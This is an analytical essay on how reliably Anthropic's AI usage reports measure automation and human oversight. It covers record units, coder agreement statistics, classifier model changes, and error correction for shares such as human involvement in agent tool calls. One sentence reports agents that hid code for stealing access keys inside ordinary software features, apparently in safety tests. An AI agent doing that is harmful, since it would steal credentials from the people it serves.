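Anthropic's descriptions of the API data can be read in two ways. In January 2026, Appel and colleagues wrote that they could analyse API requests only as "isolated user-assistant pairs rather than full conversation trajectories", and that some records come from the middle of a session. The classifier may have seen only the last message and the answer to it. But programs often resend the earlier messages, because the model does not retain them, so "pair" could also mean the full request, including that history, and the response.

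Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for the same edition defines every variable in the released files, but it does not specify which parts of a record the classifier read. It defines the collaboration count for chat as the number of conversations with a given pattern, and for the API as the number of "1P API records" (1P, or first-party, means traffic that comes directly to Anthropic). The files also include the average prompt length for each task, but Anthropic scaled these lengths so that their average is 1.0. The actual number of words, which might have shown whether requests usually carry a long history, cannot be recovered.

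The November 2025 shares imply that about 11% of API records were labeled as feedback loops, which are supposed to be iterative dialogues. A classifier given no earlier messages should have used that label very rarely, although it might have applied it to a single message with an error report pasted in. The classifier therefore probably received some history for at least some records, and the correct description is somewhere between the last two rows of the table.

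The share of API records that fit neither group also suggests that some may be fragments of longer jobs, which a classifier would be expected to struggle with. In August 2025, Appel and colleagues classed 77% of API records as automation and 12% as augmentation, leaving 11% unaccounted for, compared with 3.9% on Claude.ai. In the February 2026 data, according to Anthropic, the API's automation share fell sharply while its augmentation share rose only slightly, so the remainder seems to have grown. Privacy filtering could also account for some of the missing records.

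Fragments would distort other measures too. Appel and colleagues found that Claude succeeded at 67% of tasks on Claude.ai but only 49% on the API, and suggested that chat users benefit from being able to clarify and correct course. That may be right, but if an API user corrects a bad answer in the next request, the failure and the correction are in separate records, and the first record still counts as a failure. The same problem affects the estimated time people spent on a task with Claude's help, which averaged 15 minutes for a conversation and five minutes for an API record.

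### When one request is the whole job

Defenders of the API figure can reply that many API requests are complete tasks. Appel and colleagues found customers using Claude to sort emails into predefined categories and to write personalised sales emails. A program that sorts emails sends one message and receives one category. That exchange isn't part of a longer conversation, so the single request and response is the correct unit to count. In their September 2025 report, Appel and colleagues also thought it intuitive that programmatic access lends itself to automation, since businesses supply the context and Claude's output goes directly to end users or other systems.

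This reply is convincing for sorting emails but less so for software, which accounts for nearly half of API traffic. The most common API task in November 2025 was modifying software to correct errors, which made up one in ten records. Fixing a bug often takes several attempts, and an agent can make dozens of requests in one job.

Even for one-off jobs, the unit that suits a study of labour may not suit a study of oversight. A company that uses AI to sort 10,000 emails a day decides once whether to supervise it, and may have an employee check 50 of the results every Friday. The natural case for studying oversight is therefore the whole deployment, meaning the program and the people responsible for it. Counting by record would give 10,000 directive cases a day whether or not anyone did the Friday check.

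### Linking requests into sessions

The most direct solution would be to group API requests into sessions, and Anthropic has called for research across the industry into how to do this while protecting privacy.

Customers could help by attaching the same random identifier to every request in a session. They would have to agree on when a session ends, which is difficult because a programmer might leave an agent idle overnight and resume in the morning, or one agent might pass parts of a job to five others that work at the same time. Anthropic notes that many of the most sophisticated agents used a single conversational thread a year earlier, whereas some now consist of several agents that run for hours.

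Without identifiers, the provider could look for requests that repeat the text of earlier ones. This would work for a simple chat program, but not for software that shortens or summarises the history to save money. Researchers would also need to pick sessions at random and retrieve every request in each one, because a random sample of a million records will include few complete sessions. Privacy is an obstacle to this, since a full session reveals much more about a customer's business than a single request does.

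Some of the information is available without linking records. If requests carry their full history, the classifier can count the human messages in each one. In the example of 100 pieces of work, leaving out the agents, 100 records would contain one human message and 50 would contain two, so half of the pieces must have continued past the first exchange. Researchers would get the same answer from whole conversations. The method fails when programs cut the history or insert made-up exchanges as examples for the model, but it would be easy to try, and Anthropic could publish the counts without revealing anything about individual customers.

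Researchers could also match the units by splitting Claude.ai conversations into single exchanges and labelling them exactly as they label API records. If the directive share for chat then rose from 32% to near the API's 64%, the difference in units would explain most of the gap. If the share barely moved, premise 2 would matter much less than it appears to.

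## Whether the classifier gives the same label twice

Premise 3 is that the labels are repeatable. Matching the units would not help much if the classifier labeled the same record differently on each run. Content analysts test repeatability by having two or more coders label the same records separately and comparing the results.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, distinguish three kinds of reliability. Labels are stable if the same coder gives them again on a second occasion, reproducible if different coders arrive at them from the same instructions, and accurate if they match a known standard. They regard reproducibility as arguably the strongest kind and the most feasible to test.

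For the test to work, coders must not consult each other, because one may persuade the other. They must also follow the same written rules, so that someone else could repeat the work. The records should be a random sample of the material. The coders should be ordinary enough that researchers could find others like them, because if only the inventor of a category can recognise it, the counts depend on that person's judgement.

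### Correcting for chance

The percentage of records on which the coders agree is the simplest result to report, but a high percentage can mean very little. In August 2025, automation made up about 87% of the API records that fitted either group. A coder who labeled all of those records automation without opening any would agree with a careful coder about 87% of the time.

Cohen's kappa removes this advantage by comparing the coders' agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

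κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of records on which two coders agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Multiplying the two coders' shares for each label and adding the products gives Pₑ. Kappa is 1 if the coders agree on every record and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. The coder who never opens a record scores 0, because Pₒ and Pₑ are both 0.87.

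Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For unordered labels such as the collaboration patterns, Dₒ is how often two labels for the same record differ. Dₑ is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole set would differ. Alpha works with any number of coders and with missing labels. With two coders and a large sample, it nearly equals kappa if one coder uses each label about as often as the other does.

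Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least .800 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between .667 and .800. If two coders recognise some records and guess the rest, choosing each label as often as it occurs overall, alpha equals the share of records they recognise. An alpha of .800 is therefore like guessing one record in five, and .667 is like guessing one in three.

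The cut-offs are conventions, and Krippendorff says the right standard depends on how serious a wrong conclusion would be. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide to a text-analysis program, lists .900 as a possible minimum alongside .667 and .800. The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed a more lenient scale in 1977, now widely used, in which values from .61 to .80 count as "substantial". A value of .65 could therefore be praised in one journal but be too low for publication in another. Hayes and Krippendorff add that researchers need to know whether the remaining errors are tolerable, so checking whether agreement is better than chance is not the right test.

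An estimate of alpha is also uncertain. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five coders rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles and reached an alpha of .76, with a 95% confidence interval from .71 to .81. The chance that the true alpha was below the required minimum would be about 1% if that minimum were .70 and about 95% if it were .80.

### The same 90% on chat and on the API

Suppose two coders sort 100 chats and 100 API records into automation and augmentation, and agree on 90 in each set. The chats are split evenly, roughly as they were on Claude.ai in 2025, and the API records are split 87 to 13.

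| | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders choose automation | 45 | 82 |
| Both coders choose augmentation | 45 | 8 |
| The coders disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 77% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.56 |

For the API records, chance agreement is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13, or about 0.774. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.56. By Krippendorff's thresholds, 90% agreement is adequate for chat but too low to support even tentative conclusions about the API. The coders would have to agree on about 95.5% of the API records to reach a kappa of 0.80.

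The difference comes from the rarer label. When one coder labels a chat as augmentation, the other agrees in 45 cases out of 50, compared with only eight out of 13 on the API.

These disagreements may not change the overall automation share. If the ten are evenly divided, both coders still report that 87% of API records are automation. But finer results, such as which tasks businesses do collaboratively, would be less reliable, because each coder would label as automation nearly four in ten of the records that the other labels as augmentation.

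### Is kappa too harsh on lopsided data?

Some statisticians object that kappa is unfair when one label is very common. The coders in the example disagree ten times in each set, so it seems odd to rate them good on one set and poor on the other.

Several alternatives give a higher value. Bennett's S assumes that a guessing coder picks every available label equally often, so it is 0.80 for both sets. Gwet's AC1 estimates less chance agreement as the data become more lopsided, and it is 0.80 for chat and 0.87 for the API. Researchers could therefore report 0.56 or 0.87 for the same API labels, depending on the statistic.

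Hayes and Krippendorff reject S because researchers can raise it by adding labels that nobody uses. If the coders' form had listed all five collaboration patterns and "None", but the coders had used only two of the six, S would rise from 0.80 to 0.88.

They also criticise kappa, but for nearly the opposite reason to the statisticians who find it harsh. Suppose all ten API disagreements go the same way, so that one coder reports 92% automation and the other 82%. Kappa rises slightly, from 0.558 to 0.567, even though the coders' totals are now ten points apart. Scott's pi, which calculates chance agreement from both coders' pooled labels, stays at 0.558, as does alpha in a large sample. Fleiss's K extends Scott's pi to more than two coders. Since the usage reports publish percentages, each coder's totals would be as useful to readers as any of these coefficients.

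Kappa and alpha are rightly low on lopsided data, because a few augmentation records provide little evidence that coders can recognise augmentation. *Inter-Coder Agreement* gives an extreme example in which two coders agree on three cases out of four, but alpha is 0.000 because one coder never used one of the two categories. The remedy is to code more records. ATLAS.ti's rule of thumb is to code enough that chance alone would produce five agreements on each label. That takes 20 records for a label that covers half the data, about 300 for one that covers 13%, and 12,500 for one that covers 2%.

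A low alpha can still mislead. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) used language models to label the structure of arguments in several genres of text. Raw agreement was highest in the genres where a few labels dominated, but according to the paper, alpha alone would make those genres look less reliably measured. Publishing alpha, the raw agreement and the totals together is safest.

### Language models as coders

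A language model easily meets some of the conditions for a coder. Its prompt is a set of written rules that anyone can reuse, and separate runs cannot influence each other. But two runs of one model are like one person coding the same records twice, so they test only stability. To test reproducibility, researchers must change something that should not matter, such as the wording of the prompt, or use a different model.

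A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different labels. In the argument study, three models each labelled every item three times, with no change to the task. Depending on the model, all three labels matched for 81.1% to 89.1% of items.

*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) labeled distorted patterns of thinking in text in five independent runs. Agreement between runs was moderate to substantial (Fleiss' kappa, averaged over the 11 labels), and GPT-4 was more consistent than the newer GPT-4o. In *Introducing HALC* (2025), researchers had two Mistral models code 100 comments 50 times with each of 100 prompts, which took 500,000 requests per model. The researchers repeated each prompt this often because a single run can't reliably show which prompt is better. They found a linear relationship between a prompt's average accuracy and the variation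 between its repetitions.

Rewording a prompt can change a classifier's labels more than running the same prompt again. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and used them to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a person, a number or a location. Liu set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness. GPT-4o mini sorted 80.8% of the questions correctly with a prompt that began "Examine the meaning of the question" and 54.6% with one that began "If someone asks the following question". For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, accuracy ranged from 39.2% to 75.6% across the prompts. Results varied less when the models judged whether political claims were true, a task that depends more on knowledge than interpretation.

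Liu proposes running several prompts and taking the most common label. Voting across ten prompts cut the variation by about 90% and raised average accuracy by about 9%, at ten times the cost. Voting would not correct a mistake that most of the prompts produce.

Labels may also be unstable because the records are unclear. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers gave each model 64 versions of a prompt for every text. The models' labels generally varied more on texts where human coders had also disagreed. If the same holds for usage logs, labels would probably vary for Anthropic's example of making an email more casual, which fits two of the patterns. Clearer rules might then help more than a better model.

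The order of the options is also worth testing, because language models sometimes favour an answer because of its position in a list. Researchers could shuffle the five collaboration patterns for each record and check whether each pattern's share of the records changes.

The hardest test of a classifier's consistency is to change the model. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a model to rate work tasks on a four-level scale of exposure to automation, then gave the same prompt to OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini. The two models chose the same level for 48.1% of the 18,169 tasks and agreed on whether the task was exposed at all for 75.1%. The disagreement was systematic, as the OpenAI model used the middle of the scale more and so gave a rating of slightly exposed to many tasks that the original model had placed at zero.

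In the argument study, all three models agreed on 79.2% of items. Alpha over all nine judgements was 0.712, which would support only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule.

These experiments used other texts and categories, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B are much weaker than the models Anthropic uses to classify conversations. Anthropic's labels could well be more stable. But picking the "primary" pattern in a long conversation takes interpretation, and Liu found the most variation where interpretation was needed.

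### How researchers check questions about Claude

Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that its log-analysis tool is "sensitive to a question's wording". Its own researchers deal with this by revising their questions over many weeks. Outside teams had to test theirs on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic removed one question from a University of Oxford team's results because it strongly suspected that the prompt was badly phrased.

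Researchers may test a classifier's questions on only a few conversations. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford team (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a Claude model's labels with their own on ten WildChat conversations per question, and the labels matched 56% of the time. The team then rewrote the prompts until the labels matched 100% of the time on the same conversations, and used the questions on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations.

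The final figure shows that the prompts fit the examples they were written to fit. Even ten correct labels out of ten on fresh conversations would have been weak evidence, because a classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time would get all ten right about one time in 18. The team also checked on 10,000 more conversations that the labels were spread across the categories. This check can reveal a classifier that always gives the same label, but one that picked labels at random would get the best possible score.

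In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. It also recommends giving the model an option for when no category applies. Anthropic's question about collaboration patterns follows both recommendations, with fixed categories and a "None" option.

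### Why related models can agree too easily

Anthropic could test its labels by having two of its own models classify the same records, but high agreement would be weak evidence that the labels are correct. Suppose there are two possible labels and each model mislabels 10% of the records. The models will agree on 82% of the records if their errors are independent, and on all of them if they make the same errors.

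Two versions of Claude probably learned from much of the same material, so both could misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. A model from another company would be a better second coder, though it too will have learned from much of the same public text. Trained people applying the written rules would be better still, at least on conversations users have allowed researchers to read.

Disagreement between related models is more informative, because their similarities should make them agree. Anthropic has published one such result.

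### The 2025 changes of classifier

Anthropic twice moved the classifier to a newer version of Sonnet, its mid-sized model, in 2025. It used Sonnet 3.7 for the February and March data, Sonnet 4 for August and Sonnet 4.5 for November.

Appel and colleagues checked the first change by running Sonnet 3.7 on the August conversations as well. Sonnet 4 had classed 49% of them as automation, and Sonnet 3.7 classed 45% that way. The two models therefore labeled at least 4% of the conversations differently, or about 40,000 in a sample of a million. The number is higher if Sonnet 3.7 classed some conversations as automation that Sonnet 4 had not.

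The four-point difference was enough to affect the main finding. Appel and colleagues reported that automation had exceeded augmentation on Claude.ai for the first time, by 49% to about 47% with Sonnet 4 as the classifier. With Sonnet 3.7, augmentation would have led by about 51% to 45%, assuming the same 3.9% of conversations fell outside both groups. The researchers found that directive conversations had risen significantly whichever model classified them, so the increase since late 2024 does not depend on Sonnet 4 alone.

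By November, the directive share had fallen from 39% to 32% and the automation share from 49% to 45%. In a note to the January 2026 report, Appel and colleagues disclosed the change to Sonnet 4.5 and wrote that the effects of using different models "tend to be modest". A four-point effect is modest compared with the 30-point gap between chat and the API, but it is as large as the whole fall in automation between August and November.

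| Claude.ai sample | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, automation share | 45% | 49% | No figure |
| November 2025, automation share | No figure | No figure | 45% |

The seven-point fall in directive conversations is harder to attribute to the classifier, though the classifier may explain part of it. The published shares imply that feedback loops, the other automation label, rose from about 10% to 13%, so nearly half of the fall could be conversations that moved from "directive" to "feedback loop". A new model could easily apply those two labels differently.

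Appel and colleagues called the November shift "broad-based" because it appeared across many kinds of work. This is good evidence that a changing mix of tasks didn't cause it, but the new classifier still could have, since it labelled every kind of work. The API figures give some support for a real change among chat users, because the API automation share moved only from 77% to about 75% after the same change of classifier. But chats are longer and may contain more borderline cases, so a new classifier could affect their labels more.

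Relabelling the August sample with Sonnet 4.5 would help show why the directive share fell. A share near 39% would mean that users had changed their behaviour by November, while one near 32% would mean that the new classifier caused the fall. A figure in between would show roughly how much each contributed. Anthropic could also run Sonnet 4 on the November sample, which would repeat its September check and would not require it to keep old conversations. Either run would cost less than $500 for a million conversations at the price Clio's developers estimated in 2024.

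Anthropic did not give alpha or kappa for the collaboration labels alongside the results in its September 2025 or January 2026 reports, or in the main text of its March or June 2026 reports. It says it "mainly tested for directional accuracy" for the measures it added in January, such as AI autonomy. It did not name the classifier in the main text or notes of the March report, and it changed its data pipeline again in June. Readers therefore cannot easily tell how much of a change between reports comes from the method.

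This problem affects the comparison between businesses and consumers less, because the same model labelled both samples in each 2025 edition that covered both. Two coders who agree on 90% of records can differ by at most ten points in the automation share they report. A second coder could then shrink the 30-point gap by 20 points only by moving every disputed chat into automation and every disputed API record out of it. At the 75.1% agreement in *Global Automation Atlas*, the same pattern could erase the gap, but one model following one prompt is unlikely to err so consistently in opposite directions. If a different model moved both shares by four points in the same direction, the gap would not change.

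## Whether the labels are correct, and how to correct for error

Premise 4 is that the collaboration labels are correct, and equally accurate for chats and API records. Repeated runs can't establish this, because a classifier could give a record the same wrong label every time. To test the premise, researchers need a standard outside the model, which in practice means having people label the same records by the same rules.

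Some questions are hard to check this way because the transcript doesn't contain the answer. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* used a model to rate how much control the human kept in each conversation, on a scale from a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues. One option was "AI agent and human form equal partnership, outperforming either alone". A reader can see what the person and the AI each contributed, but not how well either would have done alone. Another option covers tasks in which the AI "needs minimal human input for optimal performance", which is about how much help the AI needs, not how much the person gave. Anthropic's five patterns are easier to check because they mostly describe what the person did in the conversation.

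### The check on 150 chats

For the first study, Handa and colleagues took 150 conversations that Claude.ai users had submitted as feedback, which Anthropic's privacy policy allows researchers to read. Human raters judged whether each conversation's label was the best of the five. They approved 136 of the 150 labels (90.7%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 94%.

That is a good result for a task that takes interpretation, but it probably overstates the classifier's accuracy, because the raters assessed the classifier's label instead of choosing their own. Someone who reads a conversation marked "feedback loop" may find the label reasonable, even if they would have chosen "task iteration" without seeing it. In a blind test, raters would choose their own labels before comparing them with the classifier's.

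The paper doesn't give the number of raters or how often they agreed with each other, and other raters might have counted a different number of errors in the same 150 conversations. It also doesn't break down the 14 errors by label, and their effect on the automation share depends on which labels were confused. If the classifier only confused directive conversations with feedback loops, the automation share would still be right, because both count as automation. If it labelled 14 collaborative conversations as automation, the automation share in the sample would be 9.3 percentage points too high.

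The choice of conversations is also a problem for measuring oversight, because users who rate an answer have usually looked at it. People who copy an answer and leave without reading it are less likely to send feedback, so the sample probably contains too few of them. Handa and colleagues acknowledged that these conversations likely differ from ordinary use, but considered them more reliable than the available open-source collections.

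The sample contained no API records, because the study excluded all business customers, so the 90.7% may not apply to the API. Some API records, such as a request to sort an email into one of five categories, are probably easier to label than chats. Others are fragments of a longer job and are probably harder. Anthropic has also changed the classifier several times since this check. The newer models are likely to be more accurate, but a check on the old one cannot show by how much.

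Handa and colleagues also tested part of their method without human raters. They matched conversations to O\*NET tasks in two ways, as clusters of similar conversations and one by one, and compared the results. The correlation between the two methods was at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories but as low as 0.47 for individual tasks. Confusing two similar tasks doesn't change the category totals if both belong to the same category, just as confusing the two automation patterns doesn't change the automation share. But both methods relied on Claude, so they could share some errors, and the comparison did not cover collaboration patterns.

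The raters' judgments of the task labels show the same effect. They found the category acceptable for 95.3% of conversations at the broadest level of the task list, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the level of individual tasks. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 90.7%, because a conversation could have several acceptable tasks but only one best collaboration pattern.

### What "directional accuracy" means

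The January 2026 report introduced nine new classifiers, including those for AI autonomy and task success. Appel and colleagues tested them mainly for "directional accuracy", meaning that conversations with more of the measured quality should generally get higher scores. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too low has directional accuracy because it shows which of two days was warmer, even though it gives the wrong temperature for both.

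For Claude.ai, the team compared the classifiers' labels with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users submitted as feedback. For the API, it used a mix of internal and synthetic data. Appel and colleagues wrote that neither source fully represents real traffic. Whoever writes a synthetic record can know the right answer in advance, but synthetic records may be tidier than the requests that customers' software sends.

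The team revised or dropped classifiers that performed poorly. Answers to a simple question about task success matched human ratings better than answers to a more elaborate one. Asking the model to reason before answering substantially improved only three measures, including AI autonomy, so the team kept that step for those three. Because the team used these results to choose the classifiers, a fair estimate of the classifiers' accuracy would need conversations that were not used to choose them.

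Appel and colleagues also compared some of the measures with outside data. Claude's estimates of the years of education needed to understand users' prompts were higher for occupations whose workers had more education. In earlier work, Claude's estimates of how long software tasks take correlated with the time people spent on them. The researchers still warned against treating any of the measures as exact, and noted that Claude may somewhat underestimate the education many tasks need.

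The automation label was not one of the nine because it dates from the first study. Some outside evidence suggests that it captures a real difference between users. In June 2026, Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of up to 20 sessions from each person. People with a higher share of automated sessions reported that AI could do more of their work. Anthropic suggested that they might have learned this by delegating, or that they delegated because they already believed it. Under either explanation, the label is more than noise. The survey result doesn't show what percentage of the labels are correct, and it covers chat, Cowork and Claude Code but not the API.

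Directional accuracy would be enough to compare businesses with consumers if the classifier erred in the same way on both. If its errors differ between the two groups, they can reverse the comparison, just as two thermometers can make the colder of two rooms look warmer if one reads three degrees low and the other three degrees high.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft checked their labels

Researchers at other AI companies also cannot freely read customers' messages. So for OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had people label some WildChat conversations and compared those labels with the classifier's. The human and classifier labels agreed much better on whether a message concerned work than on how good the interaction had been for the user.

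Because WildChat is public, outsiders can reread the conversations and dispute the labels, which they cannot do with Anthropic's feedback sample. But Anthropic's sample comes from the product under study. WildChat's users used a different chatbot and agreed to have their conversations published, so their use may differ from that of ChatGPT's customers.

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft studied 200,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Copilot. They had a model judge whether the AI had completed each task, and compared its judgements with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings are an independent check because they come from the people who wanted the work done. But a thumbs-up shows that a user was pleased, which is a poor guide to whether they delegated the task or worked on it with the AI. Someone still has to read the conversation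 to check labels for collaboration patterns.

All these checks used chats, so they cannot show how well a classifier recognises collaboration in records that a company's software has sent.

### Where Claude saw a human in agents' work

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents used a more direct measure of human involvement than the automation label. For each of the 998,481 tool calls in the sample, Anthropic had Claude judge whether a human was involved, how complex the goal was, what safeguards the agent had and whether the action could be undone.

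| Finding | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| A human appears to be in the loop in some way | 73% |
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard | 80% |
| The action appears to be irreversible | 0.8% |
| Human involvement, minimal-complexity goals | 87% |
| Human involvement, high-complexity goals | 67% |

The 73% and the 80% measure different things. A safeguard can be a requirement for human approval, but it can also be a restricted permission, such as letting an agent read a database but not delete anything. That agent has a safeguard even if no person ever looks at its work. The two percentages add up to 153, so at least 53% of the calls must have had both a human and a safeguard. At most 20% can have had neither.

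Anthropic's notes blur this distinction. Anthropic uses 80% for safeguards in the main text, but in a note to the same sentence describes it as an upper bound on tool calls with "direct human oversight". The appropriate ceiling on human involvement is 73%, the share of calls with a human apparently in the loop.

These figures are called upper bounds because, in a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved but sometimes wrong when it reported that one was. Another note describes these errors as frequent, so it is unclear how much the figures overstate human involvement.

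Anthropic explains that the error arises because many transcripts contain text that a person wrote even though no one is directing the agent. For example, if a website uses an agent to remove abusive comments, each transcript will contain a comment by a human, and the classifier could mistake the commenter for someone supervising the agent. An agent that sorts customers' emails would present the same problem.

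The figures are upper bounds only on the involvement visible in a transcript. Anthropic notes that people may review an agent's work later, in systems the company cannot see, so the true amount of oversight could be higher than 73%.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to operate. Anthropic published the average scores for groups of similar calls. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while agents that traded cryptocurrency averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. In the riskiest group it listed, which averaged 6.0 for risk, agents hid code for stealing access keys inside ordinary software features. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest-looking groups were safety tests, but it cannot tell tests from real use. It uses the scores to compare actions, not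 as precise measurements.

Anthropic gives two likely explanations for the lower human involvement on complex goals. Approving each step becomes less practical when there are many steps, and complex work may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Classification errors could be a third explanation. Moderating a comment and sorting an email are simple tasks that always include human-written text, so simple tasks may be more often mislabeled as having a human involved.

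Labeling errors would have to be very common to explain the whole difference between simple and complex goals. If the true share were 67% for both, Claude would have to wrongly label about 61% of the simple calls without a human as having one. That rate seems high, but a lower one could still explain part of the difference. Publishing separate error rates for simple and complex goals would show how large that part is.

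### Correcting the 73%

If researchers know a classifier's false positive and false negative rates, they can correct a percentage calculated from its labels without relabelling every record.

- Sensitivity is the share of calls with a human involved that the classifier labels that way.
- Specificity is the share of calls with no human involved that the classifier labels that way.

The observed percentage has two parts: the real cases that the classifier recognises and the false alarms.

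observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it is imperfect.

Anthropic's description of its manual check suggests that sensitivity is close to 1. Claude labeled 27% of the calls as having no human, and those labels were nearly always right. Even if 2% of them were wrong, Claude would have missed a human in only about 0.5% of all calls. Unless most of its "human" labels were wrong, it correctly found a human in far more calls than that.

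Specificity is harder to estimate, because "sometimes" and "often" are imprecise. The values in the next table are illustrative, not Anthropic's. Each row assumes a sensitivity of 1 and describes 100 tool calls, of which the classifier labels 73 as having a human involved.

| Specificity (illustrative) | Calls that really have a human | Calls that have none | False alarms among those |
|---|---|---|---|
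| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 66 | 34 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 55 | 45 | 18 |

With a specificity of 0.8, for example, the true share is (0.73 + 0.8 − 1) / (1 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.53 / 0.8, or about 66%. A fairly accurate classifier would therefore leave Anthropic's main finding almost unchanged. But if the classifier wrongly detected a human in four in ten of the calls without one, the true share would be only a little over half.

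When using this formula, it is easy to confuse the specificity with the share of "human" labels that are correct. Suppose raters read 100 calls that Claude had labelled "human" and found 80 of the labels correct. That 80% is not the specificity, which has to be measured on calls that really had no human. The raters could instead multiply it by the 73% of calls that Claude labelled "human", which gives about 58%, and add a little for any calls in which Claude missed a human. Using 0.8 as the specificity would give 66%, eight points too high.

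The correction is also only as precise as the estimate of specificity. If raters found 50 calls without a human and Claude had labelled 40 of them correctly, specificity would be 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.67 to 0.89. The corrected share could then be anywhere from about 60% to 70%, even though the sample contained nearly a million calls. Narrowing that range would require more human checks, because adding model labels would not make the specificity estimate more precise.

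Small errors matter most for rare categories. Claude labelled 0.8% of the calls irreversible, or about 8,000. If it wrongly gave that label to 0.5% of reversible actions and caught every irreversible one, the true share would be about 0.3%, and more than half of the 8,000 would be mistakes. If it instead mislabelled no reversible actions but missed half of the irreversible ones, the true share would be 1.6%. A classifier could be right about more than 99% of calls in both cases, even though the true shares differ by a factor of about five, so overall accuracy is a very poor guide to the count of a rare event.

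When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula fails because it divides by zero. Such a classifier is equally likely to label a human as present whether or not there is one, so its labels contain no information about the true share.

### When the errors differ between groups

Suppose the automation label has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 on both chats and API records. In November 2025, the observed automation share was 45% for chats and about 75% for API records. The formula corrects these to about 44% and 81%, which widens the gap from about 30 points to 37.5. If the error rates were always the same for chats and API records, readers could treat the published gap as a cautious estimate of the true one.

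Unequal errors can have the opposite effect. Suppose the classifier makes no errors on chats but wrongly labels some API records as automation. To produce the whole 30-point gap when businesses and consumers really behave alike, it would have to mislabel about 55% of the API records that aren't automation. To produce half the gap, it would have to mislabel about 38%. Handa and colleagues' raters rejected only 9.3% of the labels on chats, so either rate would mean the classifier performs far worse on the API.

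The classifier could still perform that badly if it often received fragments that look like complete instructions. A rater who saw only the same fragment would approve the directive label, so this kind of check would show high accuracy. Raters would find the problem only if they saw the whole piece of work. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on Premise 2, because a label that fits the record can still be wrong for the job it came from.

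Anthropic concluded from its first API data that "businesses tend to use Claude with greater automation". Ordinary labelling errors at the rate found on chats could not have produced such a large gap between the API and chat records, so the conclusion is probably right about the records. It could still be wrong about the businesses because of errors that nobody can find by reading one record at a time.

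Unequal errors can also distort comparisons within a single product. Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index that conversations by people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five points more likely to succeed. The difference was about three points among people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about four when the researchers also controlled for the model, country and type of use. Anthropic suggested that people may get better at using Claude with practice.

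Claude judged which conversations had succeeded. Experienced users also wrote prompts that took more education to understand, and a fluent, well-organised conversation may look more successful than it was. Suppose 65% of conversations really succeed in both groups, but Claude wrongly counts 10% of newer users' failures and 20% of experienced users' failures as successes. Experienced users would then appear to succeed 3.5 percentage points more often. Anthropic's explanation may well be right, but its statistical controls, such as comparing people on the same task or in the same country, would not remove this difference, because the error would come from how people write.

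Such distortions seem to be common. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies with 18 language models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models of the time led to a wrong conclusion for about a third of the hypotheses, and labels from small models for about half. Today's models are considerably better, and labelling errors are much less likely to produce a gap of 30 points than the small effects that many social scientists look for. They could more easily create or hide the four-point changes between editions of the Economic Index.

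### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Researchers don't have to choose between a million cheap labels and a few hundred careful ones. They can use the human labels to measure the model's average error and then subtract it from the model's result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call one version of this approach prediction-powered inference. For a simple percentage, the estimate is:

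corrected share = model's share in all records + (human share − model's share in the hand-labelled records)

Suppose a model labels 75% of a million API records as automation. People then label 500 of the records, chosen at random, without seeing the model's answers. Of the 375 that the model had labelled as automation, they agree with 330 and put 45 in another group. They also find ten that the model had missed, for a total of 340, or 68%. The model's share was seven points too high in this sample, so subtracting seven points from its 75% gives a corrected share of 68% for the full million.

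The people's 500 labels alone would also have given an estimate of 68%, but with a margin of error of about 4.1 points. Combining their labels with the model's reduces the margin to about 2.8 points, because the only uncertain part is now the difference between the two sets of labels, and they differed on just 55 records. Without the model, people would have had to label more than 1,000 records to get the same precision. A less accurate model would save less work, but it would not bias the result.

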